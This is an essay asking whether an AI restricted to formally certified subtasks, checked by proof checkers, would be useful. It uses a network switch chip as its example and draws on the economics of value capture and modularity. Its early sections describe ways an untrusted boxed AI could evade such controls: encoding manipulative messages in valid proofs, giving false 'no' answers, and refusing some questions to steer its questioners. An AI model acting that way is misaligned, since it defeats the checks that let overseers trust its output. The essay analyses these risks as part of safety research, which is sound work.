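# Whether most engineering value lies in architecture and integration that cannot be checked

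## What a certified-subtasks-only AI is, and the argument that it would be of little use

A certified-subtasks-only AI is an AI whose output people release only if it solves a problem they have specified exactly and comes with evidence that a simple program can check. AI safety researchers have discussed such arrangements since at least 2010 as a way to get useful work out of a system that nobody has reason to trust. The standing objection is that the restriction removes most of what people wanted the AI for. An engineer who could order any number of perfect parts would still have to decide which parts to order and make them work together, and sceptics hold that most of the value of engineering lies in those jobs.

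### Certificates

A hard Sudoku can take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. Each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes must contain every digit from 1 to 9, and the printed clues must still be in place. Those conditions are the *specification*, a precise statement of what an answer must satisfy. A *certificate* is evidence, supplied with an answer, that lets a simple and trusted procedure confirm that the answer meets the specification. In Sudoku, the filled grid is its own certificate. The checker doesn't need to trust the solver. Because a proper Sudoku has only one solution, even a hostile superintelligence could pass the check only by submitting that solution.

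A theorem's statement rarely contains the evidence that it is true, so the certificate has to be a proof in a formal language, where every step follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule. A small program called a proof checker checks each step. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) traces these checkers back to Automath, which Nicolaas Govert de Bruijn created in 1967, and notes that no program can find proofs for all statements automatically, but a checker only has to implement the rules correctly. Lean is a current system of this kind. Scientific American reports that when the mathematician Maryna Viazovska and her collaborators set out to have a computer check her proofs about the densest packing of spheres, they had to translate every term, definition and theorem those proofs relied on into Lean code.

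Let x be the problem, y the answer and c the certificate. The specification is a yes-or-no test φ(x, y), and the checker is a program V(x, y, c) that accepts only if φ(x, y) = 1. (For the Sudoku, c is empty.) Users must trust that V works correctly. They must also trust that φ captures what they wanted, because V cannot check that. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI systems attach machine-checkable proofs to their answers, but its scheme does not cover free-form prose or the correctness of the specification.

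### Confining an AI to certified answers

The simplest confinement is a gate that lets y through when V accepts it and blocks everything else. The physicist Max Tegmark favours a version for software in which a powerful AI writes programs together with proofs that they are correct, and people run the programs but never deploy the AI itself. Tegmark (2025) says in *Provably Safe AI* that the checking takes about 300 lines of Python. This is appealing because people can read 300 lines of code but not a large neural network. *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) classes this approach as boxing, which means controlling what passes between an AI and the world, and contrasts it with alignment, which would make such control unnecessary.

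This kind of gate still leaves the AI some freedom to choose its answer, because most problems have many correct ones. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010) that a valid proof might also encode a threat or a manipulative message. He proposed releasing only a single bit, which reports whether the AI found a valid answer, and recovering the answer itself through repeated questions. The user asks whether there is a proof of length 1,000, then whether there is one that begins with 0, then one that begins with 01, and so on until only the first such proof in alphabetical order is left. The AI cannot choose which proof that is unless it falsely answers "no", which no certificate exposes. Christiano relied on rewards and punishments to deter false answers, and later conceded that the scheme fails.

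### A network switch chip

The engineering project used as an example throughout is the ASIC (a chip built for one purpose) inside a network switch, the box that connects the computers in a data centre. Data travel in packets, each with a header containing its destination address. The chip reads the address, finds it in a stored table and sends the packet out of the right port. *Data Center Switching ASICs Tradeoffs* (2022) calculates that Broadcom's Tomahawk 3 handles eight billion packets a second, which would leave 125 picoseconds for each search if the chip did them one at a time.

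The lookup block, the circuit that does the searching, makes a good *certified subtask*. A certified subtask is a piece of a project that has a specification and whose solution comes with a certificate. Given an address and a table that pairs address prefixes with ports, the block must return the port paired with the longest prefix that matches the address. If the table assigns addresses starting with 10 to port 1 and those starting with 10.4 to port 2, a packet for 10.4.7.9 leaves by port 2. The certificate is a proof that the circuit gives the right result for every address and every table it can hold, which is far more cases than anyone could test.

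Engineers have had proofs like this for years. *Applying Formal Methods to Networking* (2013) lists earlier work that verified the lookup machine of a hardware router. AI systems now help write them. In *CktFormalizer* (2026), AI agents describe circuits in Lean and prove them equivalent to stated specifications, though people must still define what equivalence means in each case. *Rtl2lean* (2026) uses a language model to propose the intermediate steps of a proof about a chip design, and Lean's core checker must accept each step before the proof can use it.

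Someone with a perfect lookup block still has to decide which chip to build. Broadcom sells several, and *Data Center Switching ASICs Tradeoffs* compares three of them and gives rough 2022 prices for a switch built around each.

| | Tomahawk 3 | Trident 3 | Jericho2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput (terabits per second) | 12.8 | 3.2 | 9.6 |
| Packets per second | 8 billion | 2 billion | 2 billion |
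| Forwarding table | 8,000 hardware addresses | 128,000 hardware addresses | 1 million internet routes |
| Memory for waiting packets | 64 MB | twice as much per terabit | 8 GB |
| Features | basic forwarding | complex, including tunnels | complex |
| Price of a switch | about $55,000 | about $30,000 | about $75,000 |

Each column is a different *architecture*, the choice of a system's parts, what each must do and how they connect. A proof about the lookup block can be equally sound for a table of 8,000 entries and for one of a million, so it gives no reason to prefer either. That choice has to be based on what buyers need. Data Center Knowledge notes that the tables a switch needs depend on which applications its owners run and how they lay out their networks, and that very large table memories on a single chip are too expensive and use too much power. *Network ASIC Architecture* (Shi, 2025)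 divides the market into routers at the edge of a network, which need large tables and elaborate header processing, and data-centre switches, which need raw bandwidth. A wrong choice is hard to fix later because the chip's pipeline, the series of circuits that packets pass through, determines its features, and some features "simply don't exist" on a given chip (Lumbis, 2020).

*Subtask selection* means choosing which problems to solve, and to what specification, so that solving them serves the project. One example is deciding that the project needs a lookup block with a table of a certain size and speed. *Integration* means making the finished blocks work together and in their real setting. For the switch chip, that includes the firmware that configures it and compatibility with equipment that customers already own.

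A case from a real switch shows what can go wrong at that stage. In *Comprehensive Verification of Packet Processing*, Wang, Pan and Appel (2024) studied programs for Intel's Tofino, a switch whose owners can program part of the packet handling and must configure the rest. In one program, the author had forgotten to set a field. The compiler happened to fill it with zeros, so the program behaved correctly, but a later compiler could have filled it with anything. Verifying the program by itself did not reveal the fault, which the team found when they tried to prove the behaviour of the program and configuration together. Their other example was a firewall that had earlier been proved correct, provided packets never arrived more than 10 milliseconds apart. That condition depended on the program's surroundings, so Wang and colleagues met it by setting another component of the switch to inject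 a packet every 10 milliseconds.

Sceptics can cite this as evidence that sound parts do not guarantee a sound whole. Their opponents can reply that the whole also had a specification and, eventually, a proof. The *uncertified remainder* is everything a project needs beyond its certified subtasks. How much of it could also be specified and proved is part of a wider dispute over whether checking work is easier than doing it.

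### Where the dispute began

The best-known statement of the objection is *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, an imagined conversation that Eliezer Yudkowsky and others wrote for Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment. Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions. Bob keeps finding ways for it to do harm, and Alice keeps tightening the restrictions. In the end, the AI may only use the standard Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms of set theory to prove theorems chosen in advance. Its proofs go to a verifier that outputs 0 or 1 before thermite destroys it. Bob grants that this system "might actually work" but adds that it is "now useless".

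Alice protests that the box could settle the Riemann hypothesis, a then-open conjecture about prime numbers, and could carry mathematics two centuries ahead. Bob replies that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, hardly ever know exactly which theorem they want. If the box had been available from the start, he says, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but MIRI's own would have gained perhaps a month, because its researchers spend most of their effort "thinking up the theorems, not proving them." Alice asks whether the box might suggest theorems. Bob rejects this, because a system that picks the theorems has a rich channel for steering the people who use them. In his view, people who choose the subtasks themselves still do nearly all the work, and letting the system choose gives up the safety that justified the box.

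Bob's evidence is one small group's account of a field that still lacked basic definitions. Chip designers, by contrast, write specifications as part of their job. But the complaint also comes from outside MIRI. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt asks whether a tool speeds up research if it finds the right lemma in a paper but the researcher still lacks a good idea.

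According to a remark appended to the dialogue, the box is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to a good SAT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of logical constraints. Engineers can express a great many design problems in that form, so the box has uses outside mathematics.

Simon Fischer built on this possibility in a 2022 post. His "NP-oracle" answers problems in the class NP, those where a certificate can quickly confirm a "yes". His "IP-oracle" exchanges messages with a verifier that makes random choices the AI cannot see. By a classic theorem, such interactive proofs can settle every problem solvable with a modest amount of memory (the class PSPACE), however long the computation takes. They can also confirm a "no", which closes the gap in question-by-question extraction. When a reader objected that a one-bit answer shows only that a design exists, Fischer replied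 that such questions recover the design itself. An AI could still refuse to answer some questions to steer its questioners towards others, which Fischer called a potentially fatal obstacle.

Fischer then judged whether each use was possible and whether it would be enough to end the danger from other AIs. Building software and hardware to specification was clearly possible and would bring capital and power, but it would probably not be enough. Fischer judged better AI components much the same way. Nanotechnology would be enough if anyone could write the mathematical specification, but Fischer did not know whether anyone could. Using the oracle to find AI designs that people can understand was uncertain on both counts. The main obstacle Fischer named was the lack of a mathematical definition of the questions people want answered, which is close to Bob's point. The uses that already have specifications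 would probably not achieve Bob's goal, and nobody has written the specification for nanotechnology, which would.

Logan Zoellner's *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* (2023) suggested 20 uses, including encryption that resists quantum computers, a chatbot provably "helpful, harmless and honest", a stock-trading algorithm and a test for the existence of God. Zoellner assumed that the oracle could turn an informally stated problem into a formal one by itself. Commenters objected that a theorem prover normally starts from a formal statement, and that nobody could supply one for most of the list. For the stock market, they said, finding the right theorem would be the hard part. Zoellner conceded that perhaps two or three items were practical with systems people would build soon, but insisted that this was more than zero. The entry closest to the switch chip is finding the processor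 design that best achieves a measurable goal, given a formal language for describing chips. It looks like one of the more tractable items, but people would still have to choose the goal.

### The argument in premises

Carried over from mathematics to engineering, Bob's complaint becomes an argument with three premises.

1. Most of a project's value comes from architecture, subtask selection and integration.
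2. That work admits no certificate.
3. That work stays about as slow and costly when certified parts are abundant.

*Conclusion:* a certified-subtasks-only AI adds little.

The conclusion needs all three premises. If architecture and integration hold most of the value but people can write specifications for them, the AI can take them on as further certified subtasks and supply that value too. If they can't be certified but take less work once parts are plentiful, the AI still helps by supplying the parts. A switch-chip team that can get a proved lookup block of any size overnight might build and measure five memory budgets where it once had to argue over one, which would speed up the decision even though the AI isn't allowed to make it. If the first premise is false, and much of the value lies in the parts themselves, the AI can supply that value directly.

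Bob's testimony supports the first premise for one research field. For engineering, the first and third premises are claims about quantities, and their truth may vary by industry.

### Two standards of usefulness

In the dialogue, an AI is "useless" if it does not make a *pivotal act* possible. When Alice says the box would advance mathematics, Bob dismisses this as adding one more thing to a big pool. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* quotes Arbital's definition of a pivotal act as an action that will "make a large positive difference a billion years later". In practice, the term refers to something that stops anyone from building an AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky applies the same test in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, where he calls the problem the "safe-but-useless" tradeoff. He says that a sponge is perfectly safe, but building one does not prevent a less careful laboratory from causing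 a catastrophe six months later.

Large economic gain is a different standard, and an AI can meet either one without the other. Halving the cost of developing switch chips would be worth a great deal of money but would not affect rival AI projects. Conversely, Yudkowsky imagines aliens who will trade a safe superintelligence for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. In that case, a single certified answer with no market price would be enough. He has said that if a real pivotal act of this kind existed, it would "immediately trump everything else" as a line of research. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* (2022), which quotes him, tries to turn economic gain into a pivotal act by using the AI to earn $100 billion or more, spending the money on an organisation that monitors dangerous AI research, and winning support for an international ban. A commenter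 answered that this was two plans, one for making money and one for saving the world with it.

The dialogue judges the box by the pivotal standard, but costs and prices from chips, drugs, software and networks are relevant to the economic standard. Even if those figures showed that certified parts were worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year, Bob could accept them all and still call the box useless.

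## What it means for value to lie in one part of a project

The first premise is that most of a project's value comes from architecture, subtask selection and integration. Testing it requires a way to measure the value of one part of a project. There are at least four, and they can give very different results for the same part.

### Four measures of a part's value

The measures can differ widely for the same part, as they do for the hard drive in Apple's iPod, a portable music player. In *Who profits from innovation in global value chains?*, Dedrick, Kraemer and Linden studied a model that went on sale in late 2005 for $299.

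*Share of cost* is the cost of a part divided by the cost of the whole. A company can use it to see where its money goes. For example, the drive accounted for about half of the factory cost of an iPod.

*Captured value* is what a firm keeps from the price after paying its direct costs. In *Who Profits from Innovation in Global Value Chains?*, a talk based on the same research, Dedrick (2012) estimates that Toshiba, which made the drive, kept about $19 per iPod, or 6.5% of the retail price.

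*Removal loss* is a project's total value with a part minus its total value without that part, when everyone else makes the best of what remains. It measures how much the rest of the project depends on the part. Dedrick and colleagues think the iPod could not have existed in the form people knew without a tiny hard drive, so the removal loss for small drives was most of the product's value.

A part's *average marginal contribution*, or Shapley value, is what it adds when people assemble the project one part at a time, averaged over every possible order. It is a fair way to divide a total among contributors who need each other. Calculating it for the iPod's drive would require knowing what every combination of the iPod's ingredients would have earned, which companies don't record in their accounts.

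Removal loss also depends on what substitutes are available. Adam Brandenburger and Barry Nalebuff, who call it "added value", use the example of laptop screens in *The Added-Value Theory of Business*, published in strategy+business. Laptops could not exist without strong, light glass, so the removal loss for glass in general is the value of all laptops. But several companies make the glass, and a laptop maker that lost one supplier would buy from another, so the removal loss for any single company's glass is a few pennies per laptop. In *Value-Based Business Strategy*, Brandenburger and Stuart show that under certain conditions a firm cannot capture more than its own removal loss, which helps explain how an indispensable part can earn its maker very little.

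### A worked example

Suppose a switch-chip project earns $90 million if it has a sound architecture, a new lookup block and competent integration. If the new block is missing, the team can use an older, slower one and earn $60 million. Without the architecture there is no chip to build, and without integration the chip doesn't work, so in either case the project earns nothing.

The removal losses are $90 million for architecture, $30 million for the block and $90 million for integration. They total $210 million, more than the $90 million the project earns, because these inputs are *complements*, meaning that each is worth more when the others are present or better. The total counts the same $90 million under both architecture and integration. A sceptic who argues that architecture holds all the value because the project is worthless without it is using removal loss, and the same reasoning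 would assign all the value to the chip's power supply.

The geneticist Richard Lewontin thought that no division made sense in such cases. If two men lay bricks, he wrote, one can count the bricks each laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, there is nothing comparable to count. He concluded that when causes interact, it is "conceptually impossible to assign quantitative values" to each one's part in a single event.

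The Shapley value assigns numbers anyway, by setting conditions for a fair division. *The Shapley Value*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, lists three. Contributors who always add the same amount must get equal shares. A contributor who never adds anything must get nothing. If a project is two separate projects added together, each contributor's share must be the sum of their shares in the two. Only one rule meets all three conditions and divides up exactly the total value. It gives each contributor the average of what they add on arrival, taken over every order in which the contributors could arrive. For the switch chip there are six orders (figures in millions of dollars).

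| Order of arrival | Architecture adds | New block adds | Integration adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, block, integration | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Architecture, integration, block | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| Block, architecture, integration | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Block, integration, architecture | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Integration, architecture, block | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Integration, block, architecture | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **40** | **10** | **40** |

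These shares add up to 90, and they seem to support the sceptic, since architecture and integration get 80 of the 90. Now suppose the old block does not fit the new chip, so the team has no fallback. A project without the new block then earns nothing, just like a project without an architecture. In the two orders where the block arrives last, it now adds 90 instead of 30, so all three Shapley values become 30. The block's share has tripled because an alternative to it disappeared, although the block and the architects' work are unchanged.

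The shares also depend on how finely the analyst divides the work. With no fallback, architecture and integration together have two-thirds of the value. If the same people do both jobs and the analyst counts them as one contributor, that contributor gets only half. If the analyst instead replaces the single block with ten separate blocks, all indispensable, there are 12 equal contributors, and architecture and integration together get a sixth. So whether architecture and integration have most of a project's Shapley value can depend on how many contributors the analyst counts for each kind of work.

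### Bottlenecks

Shares divide up what a project has already earned, but engineers trying to improve a system more often ask what is holding it back. A *bottleneck* is a necessary part with no good alternative, whose performance limits the whole system. In *Bottlenecks, Modules and Dynamic Architectural Capabilities* (2014), the management scholar Carliss Baldwin argues that bottlenecks are where firms create and capture value in large technical systems.

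Baldwin describes three types of bottleneck, using the example of a railway, which can have all three. One type is a missing part. If a line has no bridge over a river, the track and trains on both sides are worth little until someone builds one.

Another type is a limit on flow, where the slowest in a series of steps limits the output of the whole. Suppose a railway can load 12 trains an hour but has a stretch of single track that lets only four through. The railway carries four trains an hour, and faster loading would not increase that. Widening the stretch to take ten trains an hour would raise the total to ten, but widening it to take 20 would raise the total only to 12, because loading would then be the bottleneck. Growth economists use a similar idea in "weak-link" models, where the weakest of many necessary tasks holds back a whole economy.

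In the remaining type of failure, the parts don't match. For example, two railway lines meet at a town, but one company laid its rails further apart than the other. Each line works on its own, but no train can run through. Neither company's track is at fault, and either company could solve the problem by adopting the other's gauge.

A certified-subtasks-only AI would be useful for some of these problems and not for others. If the lookup block is the slowest step in a switch chip, a faster one with a proof speeds up the whole chip. But better blocks won't finish the project sooner if its slowest step is testing finished chips with customers' equipment. When two parts don't match, someone has to notice the mismatch and decide which side should change, which is architectural work. The change itself may then be a good certified subtask. For example, when Wang and colleagues' firewall needed regular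 packets, they chose the remedy themselves and could then prove that the combination worked.

Baldwin's account could therefore support either side. A bottleneck may be a single component, which would favour the defenders of the restricted AI, or a mismatch among many components, which would favour the sceptics. The bottleneck may also shift from one to the other as engineers solve each problem.

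Creating value at a bottleneck also differs from capturing it. In Baldwin's account, a bottleneck begins as a technical problem, and solving it creates value. To capture that value, a firm also needs control over the solution, for instance through property rights. The owner of the only bridge can charge a high toll until someone builds another one beside it. Competitors can attack this control by finding a substitute, copying the solution, routing around it or absorbing it into a larger product. So a high profit may indicate that a firm controls a bottleneck, but a low profit doesn't show that a part was never one. Using the theory to locate value requires identifying the bottleneck on technical grounds first, because it would be circular to define the bottleneck as the part with the highest profit.

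### Who captured the value of the iPod

Apple's products are a natural case for the sceptic, because Apple designs the whole and buys most of the parts. But *Analyzing Apple Products* (Wright, 2012) observes that almost nobody outside the company fully understands the economics of its supply chain, so Dedrick and colleagues had to reconstruct them. They started from a "teardown", a report by analysts who take a product apart, list its components and estimate what each one cost. They then subtracted an estimated $30 for the distributor and $45 for the retailer from the retail price of $299, which left a wholesale price of $224. The factory cost was $144, so Apple's gross profit was $80, or 36% of the wholesale price.

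No profit figures existed for the suppliers' individual products, so the team used each company's overall profit margin. In the talk, Dedrick multiplies these margins by the prices of the parts.

| Part | Supplier | Estimated price | Supplier's estimated gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard drive | Toshiba | $73.39 | $19.45 |
| Display | Toshiba-Matsushita | $23.27 | $6.68 |
| Video chip | Broadcom | $8.36 | $4.39 |
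| Controller chip | PortalPlayer | $4.94 | $2.21 |

The suppliers of the eight main parts together kept about $35, less than half of what Apple kept. Even that figure may be too high, because people in the industry told the researchers that Toshiba's margin on the drive was probably 20% or less.

Later studies found the same pattern. *Capturing Value in Global Networks* reports that Apple still kept the largest share of the value from the iPhone and iPad, and that it could determine whether many of its suppliers succeeded or failed. Dedrick and Kraemer (2017), in *Intangible assets and value capture in global value chains*, found that Apple took most of the smartphone industry's profits.

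The firm responsible for architecture and integration does not always get most of the value. The same research describes a notebook computer on which two component suppliers did far better than the firm that sold it. The Hewlett-Packard (HP) notebook sold for $1,399 in 2005. HP made a gross profit of about $333, while Microsoft and Intel, which supplied the operating system and the main chips, together made about $240. But HP spent most of its gross profit on overheads. Its company-wide operating margin, the share of sales left after research, marketing and administration, was 4%, compared with 37% for Microsoft and 31% for Intel.

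Both sides can cite this case too. Dedrick and colleagues point out that Microsoft and Intel had already made most of the important system-level decisions for personal computers, including many of the standards by which parts connect. HP left most of the physical design to its manufacturers. On that reading, Microsoft and Intel earned their profits from architecture, even though they sold components. A defender of the restricted AI can answer that the profits came from selling processors and software that nobody could easily replace. The profit figures can't show which explanation is right, because each company did both kinds of work and sold the results at a single price.

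### Why Apple's profit does not measure its design work

The figure of $80 per iPod does not measure what Apple's design work was worth, though that work was certainly worth something. Dedrick and colleagues count skill in system integration among the reasons for the iPod's success and credit Apple's engineers with fitting the components into an unusually thin case.

Apple's gross profit of $80 per iPod had to cover research, marketing, warranties and other overheads. Apple and HP spent almost the same share of their sales on research and development in 2005, 3.8% and 4.0%, yet Apple's operating margin was 11.8%, about three times HP's. Apple's engineers may have been better, but Apple also had advantages outside engineering. It reportedly spent $200 million on advertising the iPod in its first four years, far more than its rivals spent. Apple refused to share the copy protection on songs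 from its online store, so customers who had bought a lot of music there had a reason to choose another iPod. Apple's own shops displayed the product well and let the company keep the retailer's cut. When an iPod was sold elsewhere, distributors and retailers, which had no part in designing it, took about $75 of the price, nearly as much as Apple's gross profit.

Bargaining power also mattered. PortalPlayer's chip controlled the iPod's basic functions, and the company had been a key partner in developing the player. But 93% of its 2005 sales went to the firms that assembled iPods, and Apple could replace PortalPlayer at the next product revision, at most about 18 months away. Apple began to do so in 2006, and PortalPlayer later became part of Nvidia. While it supplied the chip, PortalPlayer kept about $2 per iPod, which reflects its weak position at least as much as the chip's contribution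 to the product.

Apple profited from at least one design that another company claimed. Creative Technology, an earlier maker of digital music players, sued Apple over the iPod's user interface in 2006, and Apple paid $100 million to settle. The interface was one of the features that set the iPod apart, and until the settlement, a study of captured value would have credited Apple with all the profit from it.

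The value a company captures also depends on which parts it makes itself. Dedrick's talk compares two wind turbines of the same power. The American firm Clipper kept 20% of the value of its turbine, while the Spanish firm Gamesa kept 36%. Dedrick links the gap to a European preference for making parts in-house. When a turbine maker builds its own gearbox, the profit on the gearbox counts as the turbine maker's, even though it comes from a component.

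Wider statistics have a similar problem. WIPO (2017), the United Nations agency for intellectual property, estimated that "intangible capital" provides nearly a third of the value of manufactured goods, about $5.9 trillion in 2014, or twice what buildings and machinery contributed. But the category combines branding, design and technology. For a phone, it includes the architecture, the patents on components and the logo, so we can't tell from the estimate how much value each contributes.

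The iPod study supports the narrower conclusion that a firm can earn a great deal by designing and integrating a system when it also controls the brand, the sales channel and the interfaces. Gross margins were about nine percentage points higher on the iPods than on the notebooks, but the researchers note that this difference is less than half the standard deviation among large electronics firms and is not statistically significant.

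### The gain from better and cheaper parts

A certified-subtasks-only AI would not remove anything from a project, and it would not need to be paid a fair share of the profits. It would make certain parts better, cheaper or both. The relevant measure is therefore the difference between the project with its present parts and the same project with the AI's parts:

*gain = (new value of the whole − old value of the whole) + (old cost of the parts − new cost of the parts)*

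In the switch-chip example, suppose the present lookup block cost $8 million to develop and the AI supplies one with a much larger table for $1 million, including writing the specification. If customers were rejecting the chip because its table was too small, the project might earn $120 million instead of $90 million, and the gain would be $37 million. If customers were rejecting it because it had too little memory for waiting packets, the larger table would bring in no extra sales, and the gain would be only the $7 million saved on development. In both cases the old block had a removal loss of $30 million and a Shapley value of $10 million. Neither number predicts the gain, because both compare the present block with its absence or its fallback, rather than with a better block.

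Share of cost is more helpful. It limits one half of the gain, the savings, since nobody can save more on a part than it costs now. But the AI may be unable to reduce some of that cost. If Toshiba earned its average margin on the iPod's $73 drive, nearly three-quarters of the price went on the direct costs of making it. Even a perfect design, proven correct, would still have to be manufactured. For physical products, the most the AI could save is the cost of the design work plus whatever a better design saves in manufacturing.

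The other half of the gain, the increase in the value of the whole, can be far larger than the part's own price. Brandenburger and Nalebuff make this point about laptop glass. A laptop with a broken screen is practically useless, so a tougher glass is worth the value of the whole laptop multiplied by the reduction in the chance of breakage. If a laptop is worth $1,000 to its owner and the new glass cuts the risk by one percentage point, the improvement is worth $10, even though the maker's ordinary glass has an added value of pennies. If laptops usually fail for some other reason, the same calculation supports the sceptic.

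This measure is conservative because it holds everything else fixed. A team with better parts can keep its old architecture, but it can also look for a new one that uses them better. The measure also leaves out the gain from trying several versions of a module and keeping the best. It would miss a further gain if cheaper parts also reduced the work of architecture and integration, though the third premise denies this.

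The argument therefore needs the first premise to mean that *making a project's certified parts better and cheaper, while its architecture, subtask selection and integration stay the same, would add little to its value*. This can be false of a switch chip in which architecture and integration have 80 of the 90 Shapley points, if the lookup block is the bottleneck. Testing the premise requires data on what particular parts cost to design and how much finished products have gained from better ones. The prices that chip companies pay to license ready-made blocks from each other are evidence about design costs, though they too are captured value and reflect the block owner's bargaining power.

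## How dividing a system into modules creates value

A team that can get a hundred versions of a part and keep the best one gains more than a team that gets a single improved part. But this is practical only if a new version fits in without changes to everything around it. Engineers arrange this by building systems from *modules*, which are groups of parts tightly connected to each other and loosely connected to the rest of the system. An *interface* is the agreed set of rules for how modules interact. Drawing the boundaries between modules is architecture, while finding better designs for a module can be a certified subtask. The economics of modularity offers a way to compare the value of the two kinds of work.

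### Watches and safes

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon explained the advantage of modules in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who both make watches of 1,000 parts. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, and if the telephone rings, the unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. If Hora is interrupted, he loses only the unit he is working on.

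Suppose a watchmaker has a 1% chance of being interrupted each time he adds a part. To complete an unbroken run of n parts, he must place an average of (0.99⁻ⁿ − 1)/0.01 parts. Tempus needs a run of 1,000, which takes about 2.3 million placements per watch. Hora needs 111 runs of ten (100 small units, ten larger ones and the watch itself), which take about 1,170 placements. Simon roughly estimated that Tempus would take 4,000 times as long. The exact ratio is nearer 2,000, which is still enough to put Tempus out of business.

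Simon thought that most complex systems have this layered structure. He called them *nearly decomposable*, meaning that the interactions between subsystems are weak but not negligible. Most of the trouble with modules comes from weak interactions that designers overlooked.

Simon's other example is closer to the restricted AI. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a thief who tries combinations blindly needs about 5 × 10¹⁹ attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief needs about 50 attempts per dial, or 500 in all. The click helps because it lets the thief test each dial separately. A certificate is weaker evidence than a click, because a part can meet its specification without helping the whole system work.

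### Hiding decisions inside modules

Simon's story leaves open where to draw the boundaries. David Parnas, a software engineer, gave an influential answer in 1972. His example was a program that takes a list of titles and produces an alphabetical index with an entry for every word in every title. The obvious way to divide the program is by processing step, with separate modules for reading the titles, rearranging the words, sorting the results, and printing them. But then every module depends on how the program stores the titles in memory, so a programmer who wants to change the storage format must rewrite them all.

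Parnas proposed starting with the decisions most likely to change and hiding each one in its own module, an approach he called *information hiding*. One module would store the titles, and the others would call it to get words, so their code would not depend on how the words are stored. Changing the format would then affect only that module.

In a switch chip, the lookup block can hide how it searches the table. If neighbouring blocks rely only on getting the right port within a fixed time, the team can replace the search method whenever it finds a better one. Information hiding also makes certified subtasks easier to write, because a module's specification can be shorter when its neighbours need to know less about it.

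### The option model

Baldwin and her colleague Kim Clark turned these ideas into a formula in their book *Design Rules* (2000). They treated a new design as an *option*, which is the right, but not the obligation, to do something. The team adopts the new design only if it is better than the old one, so the most it can lose is the cost of the attempt.

For an undivided system, let X be the value of a new design minus the value of the present one, and suppose X is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Half of new designs are then worse, and the team discards them, so the expected gain is the average of X with negative values replaced by zero. This is σ/√(2π), or about 0.40σ.

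If the team divides the system into j equal, independent modules, each module has a variance of σ²/j and a standard deviation of σ/√j, because variances add. The team can accept or reject each module's new design separately, so it no longer has to accept a bad power supply to get a good lookup block. It gains 0.40σ/√j on average from each module, or 0.40σ√j in total. For 25 modules, that is five times the gain from the undivided system, with the same total uncertainty. Even if the values are not normally distributed, dividing the system never lowers the expected gain, because for any two numbers a and b, max(a + b, 0) is never more than max(a, 0) + max(b, 0).

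Finally, let the team try k designs for each module and keep the best. This replaces 0.40 with Q(k), the expected best of k draws from a standard normal distribution, counted as zero if all of them are negative. The value of the options is then

*V = σ · √j · Q(k)*

Clark and Baldwin argue in *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics* (2002) that Q(k) appears wherever people run several uncertain design efforts in parallel and can rank the results. Q(k) is the expected value of the best of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution, with the best counted as zero if it is negative. Q(1) is 0.40, Q(25) is 1.97 and Q(1,000,000) is 4.86.

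| Modules (j) | Trials per module (k) | Value, in units of σ | Multiple of one undivided design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 1 | 25 | 1.97 | 5 |
| 25 | 1 | 2.0 | 5 |
| 25 | 25 | 9.8 | 25 |
| 100 | 25 | 19.7 | 49 |
| 25 | 1,000,000 | 24.3 | 61 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 48.6 | 122 |

Twenty-five modules with 25 trials each are worth about 25 times one undivided design. The architecture contributes a factor of five by dividing the system, and the extra trials contribute another factor of five.

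Cheap certified parts would raise k. Going from 25 trials to a million multiplies the value of the options by about 2.5 without any change to the architecture. This is hard to reconcile with the first premise if it means that better certified parts would add little. But the gain requires 40,000 times as many trials. An architect who divides the system into four times as many modules doubles the value, and one who divides it into about 150 modules instead of 25 gets about the same gain as from a million trials. Whether this is possible depends on the system, which may have no more weak connections to cut along.

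### What trials and interfaces cost

In *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, Clark and Baldwin (2002) start with the value of each module's options, then subtract the cost of the trials and the cost that comes from the module's *visibility*, the degree to which other modules depend on its details and must change when it does. They add up the results for all the modules and subtract the cost of creating the architecture.

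Suppose σ is $50 million for a chip with 25 equal modules, so that each module has a standard deviation of $10 million, ignoring visibility for now. A team should add trials until the next one costs more than it is expected to bring in. If a trial costs $170,000, the best number is about 25 per module, and the chip's options are worth $385 million after the cost of the trials. If an AI cuts the cost of a trial 170-fold, to $1,000, the best number rises to about 2,700 per module and the net value roughly doubles, to about $810 million.

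That assumes the AI makes the whole trial cheap. If $100,000 of the original $170,000 went on testing how well the module serves the product, and that cost stays the same, the best number of trials rises only to about 40. The net value rises to about $440 million, a gain of 14%. A certificate can replace tests for errors, which are expensive in chip design, but not tests of what a correct module is worth.

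Visibility determines which modules a team can replace freely. A lookup block with a stable interface is nearly invisible to the rest of the chip. The format in which blocks pass packets to each other is visible to all of them, so changing it means redesigning every block, and new formats would be worth little even if they were easy to produce. The option model may underestimate this redesign work. *The Structure and Value of Modularity in Software Design* (Sullivan, Griswold and colleagues, 2001) applied the model to Parnas's index program and got results consistent with his conclusions. But *A Value-Oriented Theory of Modularity in Design* (Cai and Sullivan) later found that the model left out indirect effects, where a change in one module forces a change in another, which forces a change in a third.

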